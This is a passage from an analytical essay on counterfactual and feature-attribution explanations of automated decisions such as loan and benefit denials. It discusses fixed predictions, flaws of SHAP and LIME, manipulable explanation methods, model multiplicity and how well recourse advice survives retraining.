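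When a denial had several reasons, checking whether an explanation was correct revealed almost nothing about whether it offered a way out. Suppose someone compares an explanation that offers a way out with one that does not, and picks the one that scores higher for correctness. On denials with a single reason, they would pick the one that offers a way out 93% of the time for the 11 smallest models. On denials with several reasons, they would do so 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% cited facts that the person could not change in any way that would reverse the denial.

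Three language models that judged the explanations did no better when asked about correctness, giving between 84% and 89% of explanations one of the top two marks. When the models were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, picked out the useful explanation 97% of the time, but the weakest did so 67% of the time.

When a denial had several reasons, five frontier models proposed changes that would reverse it in 92% to 99% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 99%. The 11 smallest models did so in 23% to 70% of cases. When a denial had four or more reasons, the smallest successful change involved 4.5 facts on average, and the average success rate fell to 84% for the frontier models and 12% for the small models.

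Part of this failure is easy to fix. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, which doesn't encourage a complete list. Adding a sentence that asked for every rule that caused the denial raised the success rate of every open model that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three of the smaller models what exactly would need to change barely helped. Giving the same three models the complete list of reasons, calculated by the program, raised their average success rate to 95%.

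These success rates are generous, however, because an explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have worked, even if it never suggested that change. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, 37% to 95% of their explanations passed, depending on the model, but the changes they proposed worked in only 8% to 56%. The programs also simplify the real rules. The food-assistance version, for example, covers only people who live alone.

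The rules in these cases are transparent. The housing regulations are public, and anyone who reads the two rules can see that the family has to deal with both. Taylor's doubt about difference-making explanations concerns complex systems, but this obstacle would remain even if every automated decision followed a one-page list of rules.

Opacity makes the obstacle harder to notice. Someone who can only rerun a system might change the assets and the home one at a time, get a refusal both times, and conclude that neither matters. When Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study, was given the application and the decision but not the rules, its success rate fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases.

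American credit law may leave the same gap. The official commentary on Regulation B advises lenders that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. As Arunkumar V points out, a lender can follow this advice and still leave out a fifth reason that is enough by itself for a refusal.

### Decisions that no feasible change can flip

Some people could not get a different decision even with a complete list of reasons. When Arunkumar V treated facts such as citizenship and certain past convictions as unchangeable, no feasible change could reverse 45% of the possible food-assistance denials that had several reasons. The share was 70% for student aid and 86% for public housing.

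Berk Ustun and his collaborators call such outcomes fixed predictions. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two inputs: whether an applicant has applied before, and whether they are 60 or over. Both can change from no to yes but not back. Of 42 past borrowers with two yeses, 27 defaulted and 15 repaid. In every other group, most people repaid. The most accurate model therefore refuses everyone with two yeses, including the 15 who would have repaid, and nothing they do can change this.

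Any of these applicants would have got the loan if they had been under 60, so age is a difference maker, and so is the earlier application. This is therefore not a case of overdetermination, and a difference-making explanation is available. It gives the applicant no recourse, meaning no change they can make to get a different decision, but it could still support a complaint about age discrimination.

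To find fixed predictions, Kothari and colleagues list every combination of inputs that a person could reach. They leave out combinations that break rules such as "age never falls" and "two more years of account history make a person two years older". They then run the model on each remaining combination. If every one leads to a refusal, the prediction is certainly fixed. The method only requires querying the model, so it works on opaque models, but the inputs must take a limited number of values. Across three sets of lending data and three types of model, between 0.2% and 31.3% of refused applicants had fixed predictions.

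Ordinary tools for generating counterfactuals can hide this. Kothari and colleagues tested one popular tool, DiCE, on a model made of many decision trees, using home-equity credit data. For 42.1% of refused applicants, DiCE recommended changes that nobody could make. For another 21.1%, it found no change, although a feasible one existed.

Checking applicants one by one can also miss whole groups in which everyone has a fixed prediction. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) search for such groups in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*. They examined a risk score that Pennsylvania developed for sentencing, which adds up points for 37 features and rates anyone below 5 points as low-risk. They held age and sex fixed, let everything else change, including the entire criminal record, and found two groups that could never get a low-risk rating.

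*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that predicts that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record. The score was simple and public, and outsiders had audited it periodically without noticing this, so people can miss a fixed prediction even when they can read the formula.

They also trained models on the records of 29,400 defendants from New York State. They allowed the number of prior arrests to fall as far as zero and participation in programmes to rise, but held demographic facts and details of the sentence fixed. Of the defendants whom the model expected to be rearrested, 17.3% had predictions that practically no permitted change would alter. The models seemed to rely heavily on age at release and history of drug abuse.

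This method tests only a random sample of the permitted changes. If at least 1% of the permitted changes would alter the decision, the chance that n random ones all fail to do so is at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 failures in a row are good evidence that fewer than 1% of the permitted changes would alter the decision, though one that would might still exist.

### Reasons that cannot change the outcome

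Lenders often use SHAP or LIME, two methods that score how much each input contributes to an output, to choose the reasons they give applicants. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how often those reasons include an input that could alter the decision.

Their alternative is the responsiveness score, the proportion of feasible changes to one input that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, an applicant is 24, has three loans and has no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or zero leads to approval, but reducing them to one does not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that input scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

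To explain each refusal, researchers selected the four inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. For a logistic regression model (which adds up weighted inputs) trained on home-equity data, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations contained no input that could have changed the outcome by itself. Across three sets of lending data and two types of model, the figures ranged from 41.8% to 100%. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change, such as age, lowered the SHAP figure for the home-equity data only slightly, to 70.3%.

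Only part of this is due to SHAP and LIME. In the home-equity model, only 41.0% of refused applicants could have got approval by changing one input. Another 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% had fixed predictions, so no method could have found a single input that worked for either of these groups. For the 41.0% who did have such an input, SHAP's four reasons included one about 55% of the time, and LIME's about 18%.

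Even an explanation that names the right input may not tell an applicant how to change it. A tree-based model rejected one applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%, because approval required a figure below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%. Another rejected applicant earned $4,100 a month. If only their income changed, they would have had to earn at least $581 less to get the loan, so a letter that listed only "income" would mislead them into trying to earn more. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations for this model named even one input that would have secured approval if changed alone, in the direction most people would expect, to any value past some threshold.

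### Inputs that matter only together

The 36.8% needed at least two changes even though logistic regression has no terms that combine inputs. This can happen because the decision also depends on a threshold, and an applicant can be so far below it that no single improvement is enough, as at the bank with the points system.

In more complex models, one input can also change how much another matters, as debt did in the harder loan model. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun describe a lender that looks at whether an applicant is 60 or over and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. The most accurate model, judged by past repayments, lends only to applicants under 60 with at least that much in savings. Raising their savings to $60,000 would therefore get a younger applicant a loan but wouldn't help an older one. For an older applicant with less than $60,000, age and low savings are each enough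 for refusal, as assets and home ownership were for the family.

A decision has no single difference-making input whenever no input belongs to all of its sufficient reasons. This covers the older applicant, the family and the person with too few points, although their cases arise in different ways. These reasons can overlap. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least two of three warning signs, and an applicant has all three. Any two signs form a sufficient reason, and any two of these reasons share a sign. Removing one sign still leaves two, so the applicant would have to remove any two of the three to change the decision.

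A difference-making explanation is still possible in all these cases if it names a set of inputs and specifies that they have to change together. "With a permanent job, a home and a guarantor, you would have got the loan" is true and checkable. The usual list of reasons in a refusal letter leaves out that the inputs have to change together, so an applicant who reads "no home, no permanent job, no guarantor" cannot tell whether the bank requires one of these or all three.

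## Why do explanation methods name different inputs for the same decision?

Changing any one of several inputs may have been enough to reverse a refusal, but most explanation methods report only one or a few of those inputs. The original loan applicant (income 40, savings 10, debt 10) would have got the loan with just one change: an income of 50, savings of 20 or a debt of 5. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how one compares a pound of income with a pound of savings or debt.

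Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the input typically varies in a dataset. Two banks could use the same formula and threshold but have different past applicants. At Bank A, the deviations might be 20 for income, 5 for savings and 5 for debt. At Bank B, they might be 5 for income, 20 for savings and 5 for debt.

| Change that gets the loan | Distance at Bank A | Distance at Bank B |
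|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 50 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| Savings from 10 to 20 | 10/5 = 2 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Debt from 10 to 5 | 5/5 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 |

Bank A cites the applicant's income, and Bank B cites their savings. Both explanations are true, and both banks would treat the applicant identically. The explanations differ only because the banks have different data about other people.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary. They think a sensible measure would reflect how much money, effort or time the applicant would need to make a change. But this varies from person to person, and to estimate it a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues think collecting that much data would be a disaster for privacy.

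A better formula for measuring similarity probably wouldn't make explanation methods agree. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites Morreau's argument that there is no single objective way to compare overall similarity, because people disagree about how to weigh one respect against another.

The explanation also depends on which outcome the lender chooses as its target. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders usually set an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend. An applicant who only wants a low-interest loan learns little from hearing what would have got her a high-interest one, and the lender could base its explanation on the rate that earns it the most.

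### Choosing the measure after seeing the answers

A lender can exploit this freedom. The dishonest bank that hid the role of race from Alex had to design a distance measure for the purpose, but an ordinary measure may work just as well. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. She would have got the loan if she had been a man earning €28,000, or if she had been 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

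The first alternative changes two inputs and the second changes three, so a lender that counts changes should report the first. But if the lender scales every input from 0 to 1 and measures straight-line distance, the second is slightly nearer (1.025 against 1.044). A lender that would rather not mention gender can therefore compare both alternatives before announcing that it uses straight-line distance.

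Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect selective reporting of explanations. They simulated a provider that avoided explanations involving changes to sex, relationship or marital status, and an auditor who had the full code and could generate the same candidate explanations. When the provider claimed to use straight-line distance, the auditor could see that some of its explanations were not the nearest. When it claimed to count changes, the auditor could detect the selection in none of the first ten cases and in eight of the first 100. Counting changes produces many ties, which makes selective reporting easier to hide.

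Detecting a manipulated explanation is harder if the auditor doesn't know the random settings. The version of DiCE that Hinns and colleagues used replaces randomly chosen inputs with other people's values until the decision flips. They ran it 200 times on the same 500 cases, with the sensitive inputs off limits in half of the runs. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted run changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted one, so an auditor cannot infer the restriction from a longer list of changes. Even a lender that publishes all its code can omit the methods it tried and dropped. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than attempts to catch offenders afterwards.

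These results apply to auditors who judge a lender by its explanations. An auditor who can query the model can more simply change the gender in each record and rerun the model. Most applicants see only one explanation of one decision, so they can't use either method.

A model's owner can also interfere with the search. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that start from a person's data and follow the slope of a formula like the one Wachter and colleagues minimise. Such a search can stop at a change that scores better than any slightly different one, even when a much smaller change exists elsewhere.

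Slack and colleagues trained neural networks so that a small adjustment to a person's data leads the search for an explanation to a much smaller decision-reversing change than it would otherwise find. The network's owner knows the adjustment and can use it only for a favoured group. In one loan example, the adjustment added half a year to a man's age.

One of their networks predicted violent crime in American communities. The search found that predominantly black communities needed an average change of 35.7 to get a low-risk prediction and other communities needed 35.3, so an auditor would have seen equal treatment. With the adjustment, the figure for the other communities fell to 1.8. Across two data sets and four search methods, including DiCE, the adjustment reduced the changes by a factor of 1.8 to 20. The manipulated networks lost at most 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

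Adding random noise to the starting point of the search reduced the advantage to 1.2 times in one test, but the network's accuracy fell to 75.3%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. A search guaranteed to find the smallest change would be a better defence, because it would find the smaller change that already exists without needing the adjustment. Slack and colleagues also call for such guarantees, but these may take too much computation for large neural networks.

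Gradient-based searches can fail even when no one has tampered with them. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) compared ten methods on four data sets with 4 to 11 inputs, after deleting some values and filling in estimates. Nine methods always found a change that flipped the model's output. The gradient-based method of Wachter and colleagues found one only 84.6% of the time, because its search can get stuck.

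### When one input cannot change alone

Many explanation methods vary the inputs as if they were independent, but changing one input often changes another. Barocas and colleagues discuss a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose it gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two for every year in the current job, and lends at 50 points. An applicant who earns £40,000 after two years in her job has 44 points, and would have got the loan with an income of £46,000. If she moves to a new job that pays £47,000, her years of employment go back to zero, and she is refused again with 47 points. If she stays for two more years and gets a £2,000 rise, she has 42 + 8 = 50 points and gets the loan. An explanation that mentions only income leaves out the points she would lose by changing jobs.

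Some inputs depend on each other by definition. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of a medical system that suggests gaining weight while lowering body mass index, which is impossible for an adult whose height stays the same. An analyst can still enter such a combination and get an output, but no patient in the training data will resemble it, so nobody has tested how the model handles it.

A simple case shows how much can go wrong. Suppose that a loan application asks for both yearly and monthly income, and consider three scoring formulas:

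- 0.5 × yearly income
- yearly income − 6 × monthly income
- 12 × monthly income − 0.5 × yearly income

The three formulas give every real applicant the same score, because a person's yearly income is 12 times their monthly income. But if an analyst raises the yearly income by 10 without changing the monthly income, the score rises by 5 under the first formula and by 10 under the second, and falls by 5 under the third. Data from past applicants cannot distinguish between the formulas, so which one the bank gets is an accident of training. Each result is true of its own model, but an applicant cannot learn from any of them how the bank treats real people.

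The solution is to treat the two figures as one input and change them together. Looser connections, such as the one between age and savings, are harder to handle. One option is to pick an actual approved person from the data, or to search only for changes that make the applicant more like that person. Leofante and colleagues found that methods of this kind gave more typical results than methods that only minimised the change, but the applicant may hear about a larger change than necessary.

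Recommending an action also requires causal knowledge. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh report that Karimi and colleagues distinguish contrastive explanations, which relate a model's inputs to its output, from consequential recommendations, which also require information about how the inputs behave in the world.

For the original loan applicant, the bank would need to know whether a higher income leads to higher savings. It can't tell this just from data in which high earners have more savings, because having rich parents could cause both. The bank would also need to know how much of a rise in income this applicant would save. If their rent has just gone up, they may save nothing and need the full rise of 10.

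Even then, a higher score may not reflect a real improvement. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025), citing Karimi and colleagues, notes that people who follow a predictive model may make changes that do not causally affect the real outcome, like someone who turns a barometer's dial to change the weather.

### Why the nearest image is often noise

Untested changes are a particular problem for images. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. The diagnosis changes if this total rises by 40. Raising the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight by 0.004 and lowering that of every other pixel by 0.004 would be enough, since 1,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 40. A change of 0.004 is about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, too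 small to see. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.04, because most of the contributions would cancel out. The diagnosis can therefore stay the same under ordinary noise and still change in response to a tailored pattern.

A doctor would rather hear about a visible feature, such as a shadow that covers 10,000 pixels. If all those pixels have positive weights, removing the shadow by brightening each of them by 0.5 raises the total by 50, which also changes the diagnosis. But a search for the nearest change will return the tailored noise, because its straight-line distance from the original image is only 0.004 × √1,000,000 = 4, while the distance for removing the shadow is 0.5 × √10,000 = 50.

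Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) notes their well-known connection with formal explanations. The altered pixels form a contrastive set and are therefore a difference maker. Identifying them is no use to a patient, but it shows the developers that their model is fragile.

Restricting the search to realistic images would avoid such answers, but someone again has to decide what counts as realistic. Tailored noise matters less for loan models, which have far fewer inputs, so imperceptible changes to each are less likely to add up.

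### What SHAP and LIME measure

Feature attribution methods give every input a score instead of choosing one change. LIME randomly alters a person's data many times, runs the model on the altered versions and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Each input's weight is its score, which describes how strongly the output responds to that input near this person's values.

SHAP compares the person with a baseline, usually a sample of the training data. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in the set S keep the person's actual values and all others take values from the baseline. (*Shapley Revisited* (2025) gives this definition for yes-or-no inputs, with all combinations equally likely.) One then adds the inputs to S one at a time:

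SHAP score of input i = average over all orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

S contains the inputs that come before i in the given order.

For the bank's original formula, an input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The applicant with an income of 20, savings of 10 and a debt of 5 scores 10. Suppose the baseline averages are 24, 14 and 1. The SHAP scores are then 0.5 × (20 − 24) = −2 for income, −2 for savings and −(5 − 1) = −4 for debt. Debt's score is the furthest from zero, but paying off all the debt would not get this applicant the loan, whereas an income of 40 would. LIME would also rank debt first, because debt has the largest weight in the formula.

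SHAP compares the applicant with an average person, and LIME measures how steeply the score changes near the applicant's inputs. An input is a difference maker only if changing it would move the applicant across the decision threshold. Shmueli and colleagues point out that both methods explain a numerical score instead of a decision and do not provide a counterfactual.

In models that combine inputs, SHAP can even give a score of zero to the only input that made a difference to a decision. Suppose a bank offers a credit limit of £3,000 to anyone with a student account. It offers other customers £4,000 if they have a job and nothing if they don't. A customer with a student account and a job gets £3,000. Her student account made a difference, because she would have got £4,000 without it. Her job made no difference, because student account holders without jobs also get £3,000.

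If all four combinations are equally common in the baseline, the average limits, in thousands of pounds, are:

- (3 + 3 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2.5 with neither input fixed
- 3 with only the student account fixed
- (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 with only the job fixed
- 3 with both fixed

Adding the student account first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it after the job lowers the average by 0.5, so its SHAP score is 0. Adding the job first raises the average by 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its score is 0.5. SHAP therefore attributes her limit entirely to her job.

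### Proofs that the scores can mislead

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen even with exact SHAP scores. In this literature, an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, or equivalently, to at least one set of changes that flips the decision and in which every change is needed. The paper shows that a relevant input can have a score of zero, that an irrelevant one can have a nonzero score, and that both can happen in the same case, as they do for the student.

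*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. In a small decision tree in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), only one of the four inputs is irrelevant, but it has the largest score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a family of models with continuous outputs in which similar flaws occur.

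*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the difference to SHAP's averaging over cases that have no bearing on the prediction. The student's scores depend partly on what the bank offers people with neither a job nor a student account. If it offered them £2,000 instead of nothing, her student account's score would fall from 0 to −0.25 and her job's from 0.5 to 0.25. Her own limit would not change, nor would the limits she would have got if she had lacked only the account or only the job.

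These proofs show that misleading scores are possible, but not how common they are in models that organisations use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves that question to future research.

The standard SHAP software adds errors of its own because it usually estimates the scores from a sample. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that the software marked some inputs as relevant even though they could not affect the output, since all their connections to the network's hidden layer had a weight of zero. An exact calculation that varied the inputs independently would have given these inputs a score of zero.

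Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result about methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP. A method is complete if a person's scores add up to the model's output for that person minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, it gives each input the score that input would get if its effect were the whole model.

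Suppose someone wants to use these scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one input, for example that it rises or that it falls as the input increases. For continuous inputs and models flexible enough to bend in different directions, such as neural networks, the theorem implies that no test based only on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The test's worst-case rates of correctly accepting each hypothesis add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

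A model whose only input is income illustrates the idea behind the proof. Completeness then makes the SHAP score equal to the applicant's output minus the average output. If the applicant's output is 15 and the average is 25, the SHAP score is −10. But the output could be rising or falling with income near the applicant's income, and the average could be 25 in either case because it also depends on the outputs for people with very different incomes. So the applicant can't tell from a score of −10 whether earning more would raise or lower their output.

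The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. They tested how well the scores could be used to infer which direction of change in an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, LIME and the plain slope of the output sometimes did much better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

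They recommend testing the model directly by rerunning it with changed inputs. In one of their examples, the test is whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 reruns will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer difference-making explanations to SHAP scores, and it does not show that difference makers are hard to find.

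Comparisons on real cases confirm that the choice of method affects the explanation. In the home-equity data, SHAP's reasons were much more likely than LIME's to include an input that could have reversed the refusal. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit data set and got widely varying explanations. Hinns and colleagues found that switching between versions of DiCE changed the results more than switching random settings within one version. These studies compare different things, so their results can't be combined into one overall rate of disagreement.

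### Requirements that no method can meet together

Listing the requirements for a good counterfactual explanation may not end the disagreement, because some of them conflict. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) formulates nine requirements for explaining models whose inputs take a limited number of values, and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible to satisfy.

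If an explanation has to cite facts about the person such that any change to those facts would change the decision, a method cannot always provide one. The original loan applicant has no such explanation. Changing the three inputs slightly, to an income of 41, savings of 11 and a debt of 9, would give a score of only 17, and the loan would still be refused. Small changes to any one or two of these inputs would also leave the refusal in place.

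A method also cannot always cite changes to a person's inputs that would guarantee a different decision whatever their other inputs are. Suppose a grant goes to couples in which exactly one partner works, and a couple applies in which neither partner works. If one partner found a job, the couple would get the grant only if the other stayed out of work.

An explanation method also cannot always give the same explanation to everyone who received the same decision while citing only facts about each person, because two refused applicants may have nothing in common.

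A method can meet three of the requirements at once: it always gives an explanation, the explanation cites only values that differ from the person's own, and making those changes alone flips the decision. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method that meets all three is equivalent to ranking the possible changes and reporting whatever ranks highest. Nearly all existing methods are of this type and differ only in how they rank the changes. Bank A and Bank B both meet the three requirements, though one reports income and the other reports savings, so the requirements give no basis for choosing between them.

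If the lender excludes changes to inputs such as age, an explanation is no longer guaranteed, because for some applicants no remaining change would alter the prediction.

Amgoud and Cooper suggest that people may prefer the first kind of explanation where it exists, because it is short. In their example, a system suggests the beach whenever it is hot. The user can infer from "because it is hot" that both mild and freezing weather would have led to a different suggestion, so the explanation doesn't need to list them separately.

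### Does it help to give several explanations?

Several counterfactuals can be true at once, so Bank A's statement about income does not contradict Bank B's statement about savings. SHAP and LIME scores do not strictly contradict each other either, since they measure different things, but it is misleading to read the highest score as the reason for the decision.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old who would have got a loan if he had been 5 to 10 years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. They suppose that age weighed most in the decision, and object that advising him to reduce his debt and earn more hides this and shifts responsibility from the bank to him. I think the objection is right about a letter that gives only this advice, but much weaker if the letter also mentions age.

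Wachter and colleagues thought that a diverse set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the nearest one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* also accepts that several explanations can benefit loan applicants. But giving more explanations does not solve the problem by itself. A method that looks for diverse changes still needs a measure of how far apart they are. And a lender that wants to hide the role of gender can offer five different combinations of income, savings and debt.

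A more reliable approach is to report, for every input, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision by itself, or to state that no such change exists. This requires no common scale, because the lender compares changes in income only with other changes in income. Bank A and Bank B would send the same letter, listing an income of 50, savings of 20 and a debt of 5. It would also be harder for the lender to leave out gender or race if the list had to cover every input in the model.

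Such a list has drawbacks. Barocas and colleagues warn that giving people more explanations, or letting them explore changes themselves, eventually risks revealing the model, as the three figures in the loan example already do. The problem of inputs that cannot change alone also remains, unless the lender groups them.

The choice of scale matters again when people have to change several inputs together. An applicant may be able to make up for a smaller rise in income by paying off more debt, and there can be thousands of such combinations. But the applicant can supply the scale. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note that users could in theory say which changes they are willing to make, and that a search could take this into account. Someone who can pay off debt but cannot earn more only needs to know how much debt to pay off, and the lender does not have to find out why they cannot earn more.

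## Does a difference maker stay one when the model is retrained or rerun?

An applicant who learns that an income of 50 would have got them the loan may need two years to reach it. Suppose the bank retrains its model in the meantime and the threshold rises from 20 to 21. The applicant reapplies with an income of 50, savings of 10 and a debt of 10, scores 20, and is refused again. They would now need an income of 52.

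The explanation has failed only as advice. People can still use it to check and contest the first decision, as long as the bank keeps the old model and the applicant's old data. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) reports that Ferrario and Loi call such failures "unfortunate counterfactual events". *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) points out that lenders also lose credibility when people follow their advice and fail.

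### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Retraining can change decisions even if the new model is no more accurate than the old one. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" when about equally accurate models decide the same case differently. Two models that are each wrong about 20% of people can disagree on up to 40% of people if they are wrong about different ones.

Real models often disagree less. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that someone will return to prison after release. They built 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two systems agreed about 91% of people. All 78 agreed about roughly 70% of people, and the disagreements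 were mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

The points the systems gave each factor varied much more than their predictions did. Two systems can therefore rate the same person as high-risk even though different changes would have lowered each rating. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an extreme case in which two credit-scoring models made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. As with the three formulas for yearly and monthly income, we cannot tell the two models apart using data about real people.

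The 91% may overstate how stable the predictions are, since all 78 systems learned from the same past releases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) tested the effect of reusing data. It used artificial cases, half of which no model could predict better than chance. Ten thousand models trained on one sample made similar predictions even on many of the unpredictable cases. Just 200 models trained on randomly resampled data disagreed far more.

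For credit, Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, trained up to 20 models on each of nine data sets and kept those that ranked people almost as well as the best one. On average, the others disagreed with the best model about 6.2% of people in the larger class and 13.8% in the smaller class, which Cavus associates with higher-risk applicants. Near the threshold, the rate was between 50% and 80%. (The standard for "almost as well" was fairly loose, at 5% below the best, so a stricter one might give lower figures.)

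For an applicant near the threshold, the bank's choice of model may have been as much a difference maker as their income, but a list of inputs leaves it out. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes a conflict ratio, which is the share of comparable models that give the minority decision for a given person. If 30 of 100 comparable models would approve a refused applicant, the ratio is 0.3. The paper proposes giving this figure to the organisation that uses the system, but it could also support an applicant's appeal.

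Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 comparable systems assigns. A person then counts as high-risk only if all the systems agree, so a change that lowers the rating in any one of them is enough to remove the high-risk label. Among people who did not return to prison, this policy wrongly predicted a return for 27.8%, compared with 43.0% for single systems. But it also missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17.0% for single systems.

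### How often the advice fails

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals still work after the model changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four data sets and computed counterfactuals for cases with an unfavourable prediction. They made 200 changed versions of each network, for example by resampling, adding or deleting training data, or by starting from different random weights. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked in 68% of tests on breast cancer data, 60% on wine quality, 59% on diabetes and 52% on home-equity credit.

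These failure rates are high, given that retraining on resampled data changed only 4.9% of the networks' predictions. They are probably high because a search for the smallest change stops just past the threshold, where small differences between models matter most. An income of 50 gives the loan applicant a score of exactly 20, so any rise in the threshold leads to a refusal. If retraining is as likely to raise the threshold as to lower it, such advice will survive about half the time, which is close to the result for home-equity credit.

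The bank could leave a margin by recommending an income of 54. This gives a score of 22, which would still be enough if the threshold rose to 21 or 22. But if the threshold stayed at 20, the applicant would have had to earn 4 more than necessary.

Robust counterfactual methods choose such a margin systematically. RobX, for example, tries 1,000 slightly altered versions of a candidate on the current model, and moves the candidate towards a safer past case if the scores are too low or vary too much. BetaRCE trains 32 models on resampled data and looks for a change that most of them would accept. APΔS makes small random changes to the network's weights. If all 1,378 of these leave the favourable prediction in place, one can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of such changes would. (According to Artelt and colleagues, it is mostly still unknown how hard it is to compute the smallest change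 that survives a given set of model changes.)

Kostrzewa and Zięba got the following results on the home-equity data. The distance is the average change per input, scaled by how much that input typically varies.

| Method | Still works after a model change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest suitable past case | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
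| RobX | 100.0% | 0.959 |

RobX was almost perfectly reliable on all four data sets, but its changes were 1.7 to 3 times as large as those from the method of Wachter and colleagues. APΔS made smaller changes than that method and was more reliable, but on the breast cancer data only 58.5% of its counterfactuals remained valid overall, and only 11% did when the network started from different random weights. A lender therefore cannot assume that a method that does well on one kind of data or update will do well on another.

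A lender can test this on its own models before it sends out any advice. Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle, since BetaRCE took about 0.02 seconds per person once the 32 models were ready. The experiments used only numerical inputs, did not hold facts such as age fixed, and simulated the model changes instead of following a real lender's updates, so some questions remain open. Some older results may be less solid. *RecourseBench* (2026) tried to reproduce 72 published figures for a robust method called ROAR, and 36 fell within its 15% tolerance. The figures for reliability mostly came out close, but those for how much a person would have to change often did not.

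A margin can also help when the bank's data about the person are incomplete. Leofante and colleagues tested this on records with missing inputs. With one input missing, the recommended change worked for the true data in a median of 86% of cases with robust methods and 71% with other methods. With three missing, the figures fell to 70% and 59%.

The bank could promise to approve anyone who makes the original change within, say, two years, instead of asking the applicant for a larger change. An income of 50 would then be enough however the model changed. The bank would have to lend to some people whom its new model classifies as too risky, but it can usually bear that risk better than the applicant can.

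### When the model stays the same but the world changes

Advice can fail even if the model stays the same. Suppose rising rents reduce the original applicant's savings by 2 a year. After two years they have savings of 6, and an income of 50 gives a score of only 25 + 3 − 10 = 18. They now need an income of 54, or 58 if they take four years. A fixed margin that is large enough after two years can be too small after four.

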